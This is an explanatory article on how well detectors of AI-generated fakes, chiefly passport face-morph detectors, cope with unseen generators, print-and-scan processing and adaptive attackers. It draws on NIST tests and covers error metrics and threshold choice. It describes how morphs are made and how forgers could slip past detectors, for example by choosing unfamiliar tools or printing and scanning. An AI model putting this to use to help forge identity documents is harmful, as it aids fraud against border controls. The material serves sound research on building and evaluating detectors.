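# Do detectors of AI-generated deception work on unseen generators and against adaptive attackers?

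## What detectors measure and how their errors are counted

A detector of AI-generated deception is a program that scores how likely an item is to be synthetic, manipulated or deceptive. The item may be a passport photo, a picture posted online, a recorded voice, an essay or a language model's answer. Developers usually build a detector by training a machine-learning classifier to tell fakes from genuine items, using examples of both. A fake's generator is the software or model that made it.

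Many detectors do very well on fakes from the generators used to train them. In practice, they are also used on fakes from other generators, because new ones keep appearing and a forger can pick any of them. Some forgers will also know about the detector and work around it. How much accuracy remains under these conditions varies a good deal across media and detectors. Face morphing is a convenient first case because the attack is simple to describe and, since 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published tests of morph detectors on images that the developers had never seen.

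### How two people can share one passport

A morph is a face photo blended from two or more people so that each of them can pass as its subject. *Morphing Attack Detection* (Raja, Ferrara and colleagues, 2020) describes a scenario in which someone with a reason to hide teams up with a similar-looking person who has no criminal record. The accomplice applies for a passport with the morph. If the officer accepts the likeness, the agency issues a genuine document, and both people can travel on it. The scheme requires an agency that accepts photos from applicants, as many do, instead of taking its own.

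The older way to make a morph works directly on the two photos. *Enhancing Single-Image Facial Demorphing using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the steps. The software finds matching landmarks on both faces, such as points on the eyes, nose and mouth, and computes a position between each pair. It then divides the faces into triangles with the landmarks as corners, stretches each triangle to fit the in-between shape, and blends the pixels. Some tools also average the area outside the face, which leaves artifacts around the hair and neck. Others blend only the face and keep one person's hair and background. A careful forger can touch up remaining flaws by hand.

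The newer method blends the two faces inside a generative model. The model encodes each photo as a list of numbers, interpolates between the two lists, and decodes the result into a new picture. *Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026) starts with a face-recognition network that reduces each photo to 512 numbers representing identity. It converts these into inputs for an image generator, blends the two inputs equally, and generates a face from the blend, copying the pose from one of the originals. Generative morphing avoids the misaligned edges of landmark morphs, though it can leave other marks.

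Two photos of one person are never identical, especially if taken years apart, so face-recognition systems accept any pair that is similar enough. A well-made morph passes because it is similar enough to both people whose faces were blended into it. Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *Printed and Scanned*, ran morphs from six tools against four face-recognition systems. When set to accept 1% of impostors, the systems accepted between 93% and nearly 100% of morph comparisons, depending on the tool and the system. At a stricter setting of 0.1%, they accepted 71% to 99%.

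People do not reliably detect morphed photos either. The EINSTEIN Consortium's *The Morphing Attack* summarises research with more than 570 participants in which border guards averaged 64.7% accuracy and face-comparison experts 72.6%, even when they could compare the suspect photo with a trusted one. Known cases include a German activist who obtained a passport with a morphed photo and more than 40 fraudulent passports in Slovenia, according to a&s Adria's *New ISO/IEC Standard to Counter AI-Driven ID Morphing Threats*. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *FATE MORPH Part 4B*, point out that the known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work, and that the true number is hard to estimate without detectors.

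Morph detectors come in two designs. A single-image detector checks only the suspect photo for traces of manipulation. A differential detector compares the suspect photo with a trusted one, such as a photo taken by the camera at a border gate.

### What a detector learns

Training rewards any cue that separates the fakes from the genuine items, whether or not the cue has anything to do with deception. The single-image morph detectors that Raja and colleagues review rely on fine texture and the camera sensor's noise pattern, both of which blending disturbs. But if all the genuine training photos come from one camera, or all the fakes have a different file format, a detector can learn those differences instead. They are easier to pick up than traces of blending, and they work just as well until the detector is used outside the laboratory.

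File format causes this problem in practice. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) measures its effect by re-encoding the synthetic test images in the format of the genuine ones and scoring the detectors again. Any part of the score that a detector loses after re-encoding was due to compression, not to signs of synthesis.

There are many such shortcuts, and keeping them out of a dataset takes effort. For *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) collected 1.43 million genuine and generated images, the latter from 42 generators. They removed genuine images with watermarks, since a watermark would have identified a picture as real. They wrote the prompt for each fake from a description of a genuine image, so that detectors could not rely on differences in subject matter, and applied the same limits on image characteristics to both groups. They also excluded older generators after testing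 two that followed prompts so badly that detectors caught their images almost perfectly. Including them would have made every detector look better than it was. Gushchin and colleagues acknowledge that some shortcuts may remain.

Cues that do come from the generation process can also be specific to one generator. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) tested a detector whose training fakes all came from ProGAN, an early image generator, on images from newer generators, including Midjourney. The scores of the unfamiliar fakes shifted towards genuine. The researchers hypothesise that the detector had learned the marks of the fakes it was trained on and treated anything without them as genuine. If that is right, a new generator should mostly produce missed fakes rather than false alarms, which is the more dangerous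 error if nobody checks the images that pass.

### New generators, new processing and adversaries

An unseen generator is one that contributed no examples to the detector's training data. Its fakes may lack the traces that the detector relies on, and NIST has found that single-image morph detectors often do very poorly on morphs from unseen generators. But unseen generators are not always harder to detect. In tests by Gushchin and colleagues, the unseen generator Playground v2.5 was among the easiest to detect, and was easier than several generators in the training data.

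Processing is anything done to an item between the generator and the detector, such as compression, resizing, taking a screenshot, or printing and scanning. It can erase telltale traces even when the generator is familiar. It also changes genuine items, so false alarms may rise along with misses, and the balance between the two varies by detector. Good performance on one kind of change is weak evidence of good performance on another. Gushchin and colleagues retrained the detectors DMID and UFD on their own data and found that DMID ranked above UFD on clean images but well below it on processed ones.

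Recent phones merge several exposures and remove noise with neural networks before they save a photo. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) wanted to test whether this processing makes detectors mistake ordinary phone photos for fakes. Their collection of about a million phone photos cannot answer this question, because only 0.03% of the datable ones come from phones released in 2021 or later. The collection does provide considerable evidence about thresholds, discussed below.

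An adaptive attacker changes the fake in response to the detector, or to knowledge of how it works. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists slight distortions, extra post-processing and synthesis optimised against known forensic cues among the methods. New image generators and social networks' compression software also alter the traces, but not in response to a detector, so a test on a broad sample of generators and processing steps gives a fair idea of what to expect from them. A detector could pass tests on a hundred unseen generators and still fail against an attacker who can keep trying variations until one gets through.

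### Counting the errors

Most detectors give each item a score and flag the item if its score is above a threshold the user chooses. Suppose a morph detector scores ten photos between 0 and 1. The five morphs get 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The five genuine photos get 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

The miss rate is the share of fakes that the detector passes as genuine. At a threshold of 0.5, it misses one morph in five (the one scored 0.30), so its miss rate is 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that it flags, which here is also one in five, or 20%. Morphing researchers long called these two rates APCER and BPCER. The 2025 ISO/IEC international standard, *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks*, calls them MACER and BSCER.

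Balanced accuracy averages the percentage of fakes and the percentage of genuine items that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores about 50%. Unlike plain accuracy, it doesn't reward a detector for always giving the more common answer. *VendorBench-100* (2026) tests 36 image detectors on 100 images, 79 of which are fake. A program that always answered "fake" would reach 79% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

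Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 0% | 80% |

Balanced accuracy is the same in all three rows, although a passport agency would find them very different to live with.

Two further measures summarise a detector without a chosen threshold. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are equal, which in the example is 20%. AUROC is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine item. The five morphs and five genuine photos make 25 pairs, and the morph has the higher score in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, or with an EER above 50%, the detector tends to score genuine items higher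 than fakes. Five of the twelve image detectors that von Stryk and Keuper tested fell below 0.5 on a recent mix of generated images. Reversing such a detector's scores would make it better than chance, but only someone with labelled examples of the new fakes would know to do so.

### Why a threshold fixed in advance can fail

To find an EER, testers vary the threshold across the scores of the test items until the two error rates are equal. Paulo and colleagues compute theirs this way, which is reasonable for comparing detectors. But the method relies on knowing which test items are morphs, and an agency has to set its threshold before the photos arrive, without that knowledge.

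If the agency in the ten-photo example starts compressing its files and this halves every score, the photos keep the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.88. The EER is also still 20%, now at a threshold of 0.25. But the agency still uses a threshold of 0.5, and the highest score is now 0.475, so the detector flags nothing, which neither the AUROC nor the EER shows. Its miss rate is 100% and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

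In tests by Gushchin and colleagues, the detector DMID reached an AUROC of about 0.92 on images from a variant of FLUX.1, but it caught only 35% of the fakes at its default threshold of 0.5. The false alarm rate at a fixed threshold can also vary widely between sets of images. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) ran morph detectors at thresholds fixed by the developers. One detector, hdabsif-004, flagged 0% of about 872,000 genuine visa photos but 71% of about a million genuine police mugshots.

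The choice of data for setting the threshold matters as much. Von Stryk and Keuper first set each detector's threshold at its EER point on images from an old generator. Several detectors then flagged no more than 11% of genuine phone photos, and UnivFD flagged only 0.2%. When they set the thresholds the same way on recent fakes, the same detectors flagged between 17% and 91%, and UnivFD flagged 39.1%. Part of that rise comes from the method itself. None of the twelve detectors had an AUROC above 0.624 on the recent fakes, and a detector that separates real from fake so poorly has an EER not far from 50%, so a threshold at that point will flag a large share of genuine images. The low figures were still misleading, because they came from thresholds set on fakes that hardly anyone makes any more.

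Another weakness of AUROC is that it averages over every possible threshold, including those with far too many false alarms for practical use. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.915 for its image detector on a set of deepfakes from 2024. With the false alarm rate held to 1%, that detector caught 58% of the fakes, and the video version caught 24%.

Yang and colleagues explain with a little probability theory why a threshold goes stale. A detector trained in the usual way gives an item *x* a raw score that estimates the log-odds of its being fake:

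$$f(x) = \log\frac{P(x \mid \text{fake})}{P(x \mid \text{genuine})} + \log\frac{P(\text{fake})}{P(\text{genuine})}$$

All four probabilities describe the training data. A threshold of zero, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5, gives the fewest errors only if these probabilities also hold for the items the detector is used on. A new generator changes P(*x* | fake). If it lowers the scores of all the new fakes by roughly the same amount, lowering the threshold by that amount restores most of the lost accuracy without retraining. Yang and colleagues estimate the correction from a small sample of the new material, with or without labels, and report large gains in accuracy. But the method needs a sample that includes the new fakes, and no threshold can separate fakes and genuine items whose scores overlap.

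### When fakes are rare

The second fraction in the formula is the ratio of fakes to genuine items. Training sets are often half fake, which makes the ratio 1 and its logarithm 0. Morphs are surely much rarer among real passport applications. If they were 1 in 10,000, the logarithm would be about −9.2, and a detector trained on half morphs would have to output a probability above 0.9999 before a photo was more likely to be a morph than not. An agency may well investigate at lower odds, since a missed morph can do more harm than an unnecessary check, but it should then expect most of its alarms to be false.

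The share of flagged photos that are morphs depends on numbers that nobody has, so the inputs here are assumptions. If an agency receives 1,000,000 applications and 100 of them contain morphs, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine photos. If it also catches all 100 morphs, about 1 in 101 of the 10,099 flagged photos is a morph. If it catches only 40 morphs, about 1 in 251 of the 10,039 flagged photos is a morph.

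Plain accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that never flags anything would classify 99.99% of all photos correctly, while the detector that catches 40% of the morphs classifies 98.99% correctly.

An agency of that size may be able to handle ten thousand checks, which come to 40 a day over 250 working days. But each check takes some work, because people are bad at recognising morphs by eye. Ngan and Grother suggest comparing the photo with the applicant's earlier ones or asking the applicant to come in for a new picture. They also advise agencies to consider the review team's capacity when setting the threshold. A higher threshold means fewer checks but more missed morphs. Even if the detector caught every morph, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01% for half of the flagged photos to be morphs.

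Few tests can measure a rate that low. Paulo and colleagues use a collection with 204 genuine photos, so a single false alarm gives a rate of about 0.5%. NIST has a million mugshots and could measure much lower rates, but Ngan and colleagues chose to report miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 1% because they considered the technology still new. They also thought that a detector with no false alarms would be worth having even if it missed most morphs, because most agencies would otherwise have no detector.

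## Morphs from software the detector has not seen: the NIST tests

NIST opened its test of morph detectors in June 2018 and still accepts free entries from developers anywhere in the world. A developer submits a compiled program, and NIST runs it on its own machines. The developers never see the test images, so they cannot tune a detector to them. Ngan and Grother describe this as standard practice in NIST's biometric tests.

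NIST also withholds some of the morphing methods. The rest are public, so developers can download the software and make as many training examples as they like. The test therefore includes generators that a detector may well have trained on and others that it almost certainly has not.

### How NIST reads a miss rate

The morphs fall into three tiers of quality. In the 2020 edition of the test, the lowest tier held 1,183 morphs from a public website, with visible flaws. The middle tier came from automated research software, which can produce morphs in large numbers (19,978 in the biggest set). People made the top tier with commercial tools and manual work, aiming to leave as few visible traces as possible.

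For each photo, a detector returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no answer based on its developer's own threshold. To compare detectors, Ngan and colleagues also ran each one on 1,047,389 genuine police mugshots, found the threshold at which it flagged 1% of them, and counted the morphs that scored below that threshold. A miss rate of 88% at a 1% false-alarm rate means that the detector wrongly flags about 10,500 of these mugshots and misses 88 of every 100 morphs.

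This is closer to real use than an equal error rate because setting the threshold takes only genuine photos. An agency could set one using its own files, as long as few of them are morphs. But the mugshots and the morphs come from different collections, so a detector might give high scores to a set of morphs because of the camera or the file processing, and the miss rate would look better than it should. As a check, Ngan and colleagues also report how often each detector flags the genuine photos used to make the morphs.

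NIST does not count an image as an error if the detector fails to process it, which can make a weak detector look better than it is. On one set of 11,966 morphs, the best result was a miss rate of 88%, from a detector that had failed to process 61% of the set.

### The results in 2020

By July 2020, Hochschule Darmstadt in Germany, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, and the University of Bologna had entered nine single-image detectors between them. NIST had miss rates for eight of these at a 1% false alarm rate. Leaving aside a small set of printed and scanned morphs, seven of the eight missed at least 88% of the morphs in every set, and often all of them. The eighth, Bologna's unibo-000, did about as badly on every set but one.

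The table gives the percentage of morphs missed in seven of the sets.

| Source of the morphs | unibo-000 at 1% false alarms | unibo-000 at 10% false alarms | Best other detector at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public website (low quality) | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| "Local Morph" (automated) | 100 | 81 | 91 |
| "Complete" (automated) | 90 | 20 | 95 |
| University of Bologna tool (automated) | 5 | 0 | 88 |
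| "DST" (automated, with artifact removal) | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Commercial tools, by hand (high quality) | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| University of Lincoln (high quality) | 90 | 69 | 99 |

The tiers rank morphs by how they look to a person, but the detectors' results did not match that ranking. The detectors missed at least 99% of the crude website morphs and did no better on them than on the morphs finished by hand.

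Allowing more false alarms helped a lot on some sets. On "Complete", unibo-000 missed 90% of morphs at a 1% false-alarm rate but only 20% at a 10% rate. So it did detect some traces from software other than Bologna's own, though too faintly to work at a strict threshold. At the 10% rate, an agency with a million applications a year would have to investigate about 100,000 genuine photos. On the DST set, every detector still missed at least 92% of the morphs at that rate.

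Ngan and colleagues also tested detectors on the same morphs at five resolutions. Some detectors made fewer errors on larger photos, up to about 600 pixels between the eyes. But at a fixed threshold, larger photos produced fewer false alarms and more misses. An agency that set its threshold on small photos and later moved to larger ones could therefore miss more morphs, even if forgers kept using the same software.

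### The Bologna exception

The one good result came on morphs in NIST's test set that were made with Bologna's own published technique. unibo-000 missed only 5% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the next best detector missed 88%. NIST withholds the source photos, so the detector cannot simply have memorised them. Ngan and colleagues conclude that developers can build a detector to catch the output of a particular morphing process, and that detectors need to be tested on different data from the data used to train them.

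The 5% makes the result look cleaner than it is. At the threshold its developers had chosen, unibo-000 caught practically every morph in the Bologna set but also flagged 64% of the genuine photos used to make them. It flagged 9% of the mugshots and at most 7% of the genuine source photos for any other digital set for which NIST had such photos. Something about the Bologna source photos seems to have raised the detector's scores even without morphing.

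The 5% miss rate was measured at a stricter threshold. The report doesn't give the false-alarm rate for the source photos at that threshold, and the false-alarm rate may be much lower than 64%. Still, the difference between 5% and 90–100% probably reflects both the morphing method and the photos. Separating the two effects would require changing only the method while keeping the photos the same.

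### Training on one method and testing on another

In *Generalized Single-Image-Based Morphing Attack Detection Using Deep Representations from Vision Transformer*, Zhang, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025) used 1,270 genuine photos of 140 people and made 2,500 morphs with each of five methods. Landmarks-I and the University of Bologna's Landmarks-II work on facial landmarks, while StyleGAN, MIPGAN-I and MIPGAN-II blend the faces inside generative models. They then trained eight detectors on one method at a time and tested each on all five.

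A detector trained on generative morphs and ordinary photos could learn to recognise any image that has been through a generative model, whether or not it is a morph. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues used genuine photos that they had also reconstructed with a generator for the three generative methods, so that both classes contained traces of generation.

The following table shows the equal error rates, in percent, on digital images for Ensemble Features, one of the eight detectors. It combines three hand-designed measures of local image patterns, and NIST has tested it too.

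| Trained on | Tested on Landmarks-I | Landmarks-II | StyleGAN | MIPGAN-I | MIPGAN-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks-I | **0.0** | 49.6 | 0.2 | 39.2 | 34.1 |
| Landmarks-II | 48.6 | **3.6** | 29.7 | 30.2 | 27.1 |
| StyleGAN | 0.3 | 44.7 | **0.0** | 40.0 | 39.9 |
| MIPGAN-I | 23.7 | 35.4 | 17.7 | **0.0** | 2.2 |
| MIPGAN-II | 13.1 | 32.4 | 12.5 | 1.6 | **0.0** |

Each row shows results for the same detector design trained on one method. The bold figures on the diagonal are for the method it trained on, and the others are for unseen methods. Zero is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. The average is 0.7% for the diagonal figures and 26.1% for the rest.

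The clearest comparison is in the top row. Landmarks-I and Landmarks-II both work on ordinary photos, so neither set of genuine images has been through a generator. After training on Landmarks-I, the detector made no errors on new Landmarks-I morphs but did no better than chance on Landmarks-II. To catch 95% of the Landmarks-II morphs, it would have had to flag 92% of the genuine photos. Changing the morphing method was enough to defeat this detector, even with the same people and cameras.

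The table also shows that some unseen methods are easy to detect. A detector trained on Landmarks-I had an error rate of 0.2% on StyleGAN morphs, although the two methods work in completely different ways, and training on StyleGAN and testing on Landmarks-I worked nearly as well. Detectors trained on either MIPGAN-I or MIPGAN-II, two versions of one method, also did well on the other. So a good result on one unseen generator may only mean that the generator leaves traces like those in the training data. Whether two methods belong to the same family does not reliably predict this, since the two landmark methods are the worst pair in the table.

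Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. A detector trained on MIPGAN-II has an error rate of 13.1% on Landmarks-I, but one trained on Landmarks-I has an error rate of 34.1% on MIPGAN-II. Landmarks-II is the hardest method to detect, whichever other method the detector trained on. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its post-processing, which makes its morphs look more like genuine photos to a detector.

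Other designs also did worse on unseen methods. Hybrid Features had an average error rate of 0.3% on the method it had trained on and 32.6% on the others, while Residual AutoEncoder averaged 0.9% and 20.8%. Zhang and colleagues report the lowest average on unseen methods, 16.4%, for their own detector, which uses a large image model trained on everyday pictures. That average is doubtful because the digital results printed for one of its five training runs are identical to another detector's. Even if the average is correct, it is several times the error rate on familiar methods.

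Zhang and colleagues did not test training on many methods at once, as real developers would. Such training might well improve on the figures in the table, especially if it included a method similar to the forger's.

### New photos, familiar methods

In *R-FLoRA*, Ramachandra (2026) trained a newer detector on a mixture of seven morphing methods: two based on landmarks, the two MIPGAN versions, and three based on diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. R-FLoRA starts from CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. A simple filter picks out abrupt local changes in brightness, where blending tends to leave traces, and small added layers use the filter's output to adjust how CLIP processes the photo. Removing the filter and the layers that depend on it raised the equal error rate on the development data from 4.9%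 to 15.8%.

Ramachandra trained the detector on morphs from one collection of faces, tuned it on a second, and tested it on two more, then swapped the first two collections and repeated the process. The equal error rates were 7.1% and 4.0% on one test collection and 15.3% and 20.2% on the other. These were the lowest rates among the ten detectors compared, though the lead was sometimes small. In the run that gave 20.2%, the next best detector reached 21.7%, a difference well within the margin of error.

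These results measure how well the detector handles new people and new cameras when the morphing software is familiar. All four collections contain morphs from the same seven methods, and the experiment did not hold any of them out of training. The paper nevertheless presents the results as evidence that the detector copes with unseen morphing techniques. Even with familiar software, R-FLoRA would have to flag between 29% and 40% of genuine photos to miss only 5% of morphs on the more difficult collection.

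On one test collection in the same comparison, Zhang and colleagues' detector had an error rate of 15.0% after training on the first set of faces and 42.7% after training on the second. The morphing methods and the test photos were the same both times. A bad result on new data therefore does not prove that unfamiliar morphing software caused the errors, which is a reason to prefer tests that change one thing at a time.

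Ramachandra also degraded the test photos. Light JPEG compression did not change R-FLoRA's error rate, but heavy compression raised it from 4.0% to 12.8%, and a moderate blur raised it to 22.7%. Ramachandra says it is still uncertain how the detector would respond to morphs an attacker had engineered to suppress the traces it relies on.

### Where the NIST results stand now

Single-image detectors have improved greatly since 2020 on morphs from familiar software. In 2020, apart from the Bologna result, no detector caught more than about 12% of any digital set at a 1% false-alarm rate. In August 2025, NIST reported that detectors can catch up to 100% at that rate if they have trained on examples from the software that made the morphs. On unfamiliar software, the share they catch can fall to well below 40%. Because that figure has no lower limit, it is less clear how much detectors have improved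 on unfamiliar software.

In the earlier example, a detector caught 40 of the 100 morphs among an agency's million applications. That rate now looks optimistic for a single-image detector when the morphs come from unfamiliar software.

Developers can close a particular gap by adding morphs made with the new software to their training data, at least when the software is public. But new methods keep appearing, and NIST adds them to the test. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* describes a May 2026 workshop talk by Mei Ngan, who works on the tests. NIST had recently added two diffusion-based methods, and Ngan reported that single-image detectors still had trouble with new types of morph.

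NIST has also made its headline measure stricter. The summary table on its *FATE MORPH* results page, last updated in January 2026, gives miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, while the 2020 report used 1%. For an agency with a million applications a year, that means about 3,000 false alarms rather than 10,000. A detector misses at least as many morphs at the stricter setting, so the newer miss rates are not directly comparable with the old ones. Recent entrants include the companies secunet and Vision-Box, whereas the 2020 entrants were all academic.

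NIST's overall judgment is now favourable. In the August 2025 announcement, Ngan said that some modern detectors are "good enough that they could be useful" in real operations. At the workshop nine months later, Ngan argued that the best systems were very close to delivering operational value. Ngan's example was a differential detector, which needs a second, trusted photo and catches about 72% of morphs at a 1% false-alarm rate. In the million-application example, about 1 in 140 of its alarms would be a real morph. Ngan suggested running such detectors "behind the scenes" at first and investigating afterwards whether the flagged photos were morphs. This would give agencies a first idea of how common morphs are without delaying genuine applicants.

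The case for relying on a single-image detector alone is weaker. It could catch forgers who use a popular tool that the developer has trained it on, which is useful if most forgers do. But a forger who knows this can pick a less common tool, and a first-time applicant may have no earlier photo for a differential detector to use. Biometric Update reports that leading developers' face recognition systems have become much better at recognising people over the past seven years, but only slightly less vulnerable to morphs, if at all. Ngan thinks the most effective defence is to stop accepting photos that applicants could have manipulated.

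## Morphs that have been printed and scanned

Nearly all the results so far come from digital files, but many passport photos reach the agency on paper. Some countries let people upload a photo when they renew a passport. Tapia, Russo and Busch (2024) write in *Generating Automatically Print/Scan Textures for Morphing Attack Detection Applications* that in most countries the applicant hands in a printed photo, which the office scans for the passport's data page and chip. Ngan and colleagues give countries that rely on mail-in applications as an example. Agencies that receive printed photos never see the original file. A forger can also print and scan a morph before uploading it. Ngan and Grother list this alongside retouching as a way to finish a morph.

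### What paper does to a photo

A printer reproduces colour with a halftone, a pattern of tiny dots that look like continuous shades from a normal distance. The paper scatters light, which softens the edges of the dots. The scanner then measures the reflected light on a grid that does not line up with the pixels of the original file, so each new pixel blends several old ones. The scanner's sensor also adds noise.

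Neddo, Blasingame and Liu (2024) also describe smaller marks in *The Impact of Print-Scanning in Heterogeneous Morph Evaluation Scenarios*. The printer's rollers leave traces, the ink soaks into the paper, and the scanner's light can show up as a reflection in dark areas such as the pupils. Scanner software may also raise the contrast unless the user turns that setting off.

Together these steps remove much of the fine detail and keep the broad shapes. In *Face morphing detection in the presence of printing/scanning and heterogeneous image sources*, Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2019) compare a photo's frequency spectrum before and after. The high frequencies, which correspond to fine detail, are much weaker in the scan. This hurts single-image detectors, which mostly rely on fine texture. Newer results show that some traces of manipulation survive, so Ngan and colleagues overstated the loss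 when they wrote in 2020 that a scan "leaves virtually no traces". Still, most detectors trained on digital photos can't make much use of the traces that remain.

### The same photos before and after printing

Paulo and colleagues built the MAD22-PS dataset to measure the effect of printing and scanning alone. They printed and scanned 204 genuine photos and 5,483 morphs from six morphing tools, then ran eight single-image detectors on both the digital and the scanned versions. The detectors had been trained only on digital images. The faces, morphs and detectors were the same in both conditions, so the change in error must come from printing and scanning.

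The test conditions were fairly favorable to the detectors. Paulo and colleagues made large prints (70 by 100 mm) on glossy photo paper, straightened the scans and saved them without lossy compression. Even so, the average equal error rate rose from 11.00% on digital photos to 41.85% on scans made at 600 dots per inch (DPI), and all eight detectors got worse.

The table gives equal error rates in percent. OpenCV, FaceMorpher and WebMorph blend the photos using facial landmarks. The two MIPGAN versions and MorDIFF blend the faces inside a generative model, which for MorDIFF is a diffusion model.

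| Detector | Digital, average | Scanned, average | OpenCV, scanned | FaceMorpher, scanned | WebMorph, scanned | MIPGAN-I, scanned | MIPGAN-II, scanned | MorDIFF, scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfMAD++ | 1.1 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 0.5 | 26.5 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Inception-MAD | 9.7 | 31.3 | 9.5 | 2.6 | 30.8 | 47.8 | 48.2 | 48.6 |
| OrthoMAD | 8.7 | 32.8 | 10.3 | 5.9 | 26.4 | 33.9 | 30.7 | 89.5 |
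| MADation (larger) | 12.0 | 35.6 | 38.2 | 23.5 | 51.8 | 34.0 | 34.7 | 31.3 |
| MixFaceNet-MAD | 12.8 | 36.8 | 15.0 | 6.8 | 27.0 | 43.1 | 44.0 | 85.0 |
| MADation (smaller) | 11.9 | 53.6 | 34.8 | 5.8 | 51.0 | 88.9 | 81.9 | 59.0 |
| PCA-MAD | 26.8 | 60.0 | 38.1 | 62.5 | 45.1 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| FD-MAD | 5.1 | 77.5 | 27.5 | 99.6 | 38.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Detectors' results on digital photos poorly predicted their results on scans. FD-MAD was second best on digital photos, with an average of 5.10%, but by far the worst on scans, with 77.51%. It looks for traces of morphing in the image's frequency spectrum, and Paulo and colleagues point out that halftoning and resampling disturb the same frequencies.

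SelfMAD++ learns from simulated morphing flaws instead of the output of particular tools. Its average error rose from 1.06% on digital photos to 7.27% on scans, but six of the other seven detectors had a higher average error even on digital photos. Most of SelfMAD++'s error on scans comes from one morphing tool, WebMorph, and its average on the other five is 3.4%. Scans therefore still contain usable evidence of morphing, at least when the print and the scan are good.

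The detectors' average error rate on scans was 23% to 37% for the three landmark tools and 52% to 61% for the three generative ones. MorDIFF morphs were easy to detect as digital files, with an average error rate of 5.8%, but the hardest to detect as scans, at 60.7%. The average for FaceMorpher rose from 0.7% to 25.9%, mostly because of two detectors, FD-MAD and PCA-MAD. Five of the eight detectors still had error rates below 7% on FaceMorpher scans.

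The average error rate was almost the same at 300 DPI (41.72%) as at 600, but individual results changed in both directions. MixFaceNet-MAD's error rate on MIPGAN-I was 43% at 600 DPI and 28% at 300, while Inception-MAD's on WebMorph was 31% at 600 and 43% at 300. A second scanner gave averages of 39.8% at 300 DPI and 39.0% at 600. Both scanners came from the same manufacturer's product line, and all the prints came from one printer, so the study provides little evidence of how much the results depend on the equipment.

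The study also used only 204 genuine photos. The change from 11% to 42% is far too large to be chance, but 204 photos are too few to estimate the low false-alarm rates that an agency needs. If a detector flagged two of them, or about 1%, the 95% confidence interval for its true false-alarm rate would run from about 0.1% to 3.5%. For an agency with a million applications a year, that is roughly 1,000 to 35,000 false alarms. SelfMAD++'s 1.0% error rate on MorDIFF is also based on two flagged genuine photos.

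The morphs still fooled face-recognition systems after being printed and scanned. Paulo and colleagues tested the scans on the same four systems as the digital files. When set to accept 0.1% of impostors, the systems accepted between 81% and nearly 100% of the morph comparisons at 600 DPI. The lowest rate for digital morphs was 71%. One system, ArcFace, accepted 71% of the digital MIPGAN-II morphs and 89% of the scanned ones. Paulo and colleagues suggest that printing smooths away unnatural details but keeps the broad facial structure that recognition systems use.

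Neddo and colleagues found a less consistent effect. They compared scanned morphs with digital photos of the people in them, which is close to what happens at a border gate. On one collection of faces, the share of OpenCV morphs that ArcFace accepted fell from 67% to 56% after printing and scanning. On another it hardly changed, and it rose for some diffusion morphs. A forger can't rely on printing and scanning to make a morph more convincing, but the process usually does little to weaken it.

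### Error rates above 50%

An equal error rate above 50% means that morphs tend to score as more genuine than real photos. FD-MAD's rate of 100% on MorDIFF scans means that every morph had a lower score than every genuine photo, so the detector separated the two groups perfectly but in the wrong order.

If printing had removed the traces that FD-MAD relies on, FD-MAD's error rate should have been near 50%. Something in the scans must still differ consistently between the genuine photos and these morphs. The difference could be a trace left by the generative model, or just the sharpness of the original files.

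These reversed results also raise the overall average. At 600 DPI, 15 of the 48 combinations of detector and morphing tool have an error rate above 50%. A user could get an error rate of 50% by ignoring the detector and guessing. If each of those 15 is counted as 50%, the average falls from 42% to about 33%, which is still three times the average for digital images.

Reversing FD-MAD's scores would not reliably fix its errors on printed and scanned morphs. Reversal turns an equal error rate of *e* into 100% − *e*, so the error rate would fall to 0% on morphs from three tools and 0.4% on those from FaceMorpher, but it would rise from 27% to 73% on OpenCV morphs and from 38% to 62% on WebMorph. On digital photos, where FD-MAD normally works well, the average error rate would be about 95%. An agency could avoid that by reversing the scores only for photos it scanned itself, but it still would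 not know which tool a forger used, and a forger who learned about the reversal could switch to OpenCV.

The pattern also differs between detectors. The smaller version of MADation handles FaceMorpher scans well (5.8%) but gets MIPGAN-I scans backwards (88.9%), whereas FD-MAD gets both backwards. Someone with labelled scans from every likely tool could work out a correction for each detector, but retraining on those scans would probably work better.

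A detector could also flag both unusually low and unusually high scores. This could work if genuine photos reliably scored in the middle. Equal error rates do not show whether they do, and morphs from a new tool might score in the middle too.

### False alarms or missed morphs

In a small NIST test in 2020, Ngan and colleagues printed 61 morphs made with the University of Bologna's tool and 64 genuine source photos on a photo printer, then scanned the prints at 300 pixels per inch. The table compares the results, in percent, with those for digital photos from the same Bologna collection, at the thresholds the developers had chosen.

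| Detector | Missed, digital | False alarms, digital | Missed, scanned | False alarms, scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unibo-000 | 0 | 64 | 49 | 5 |
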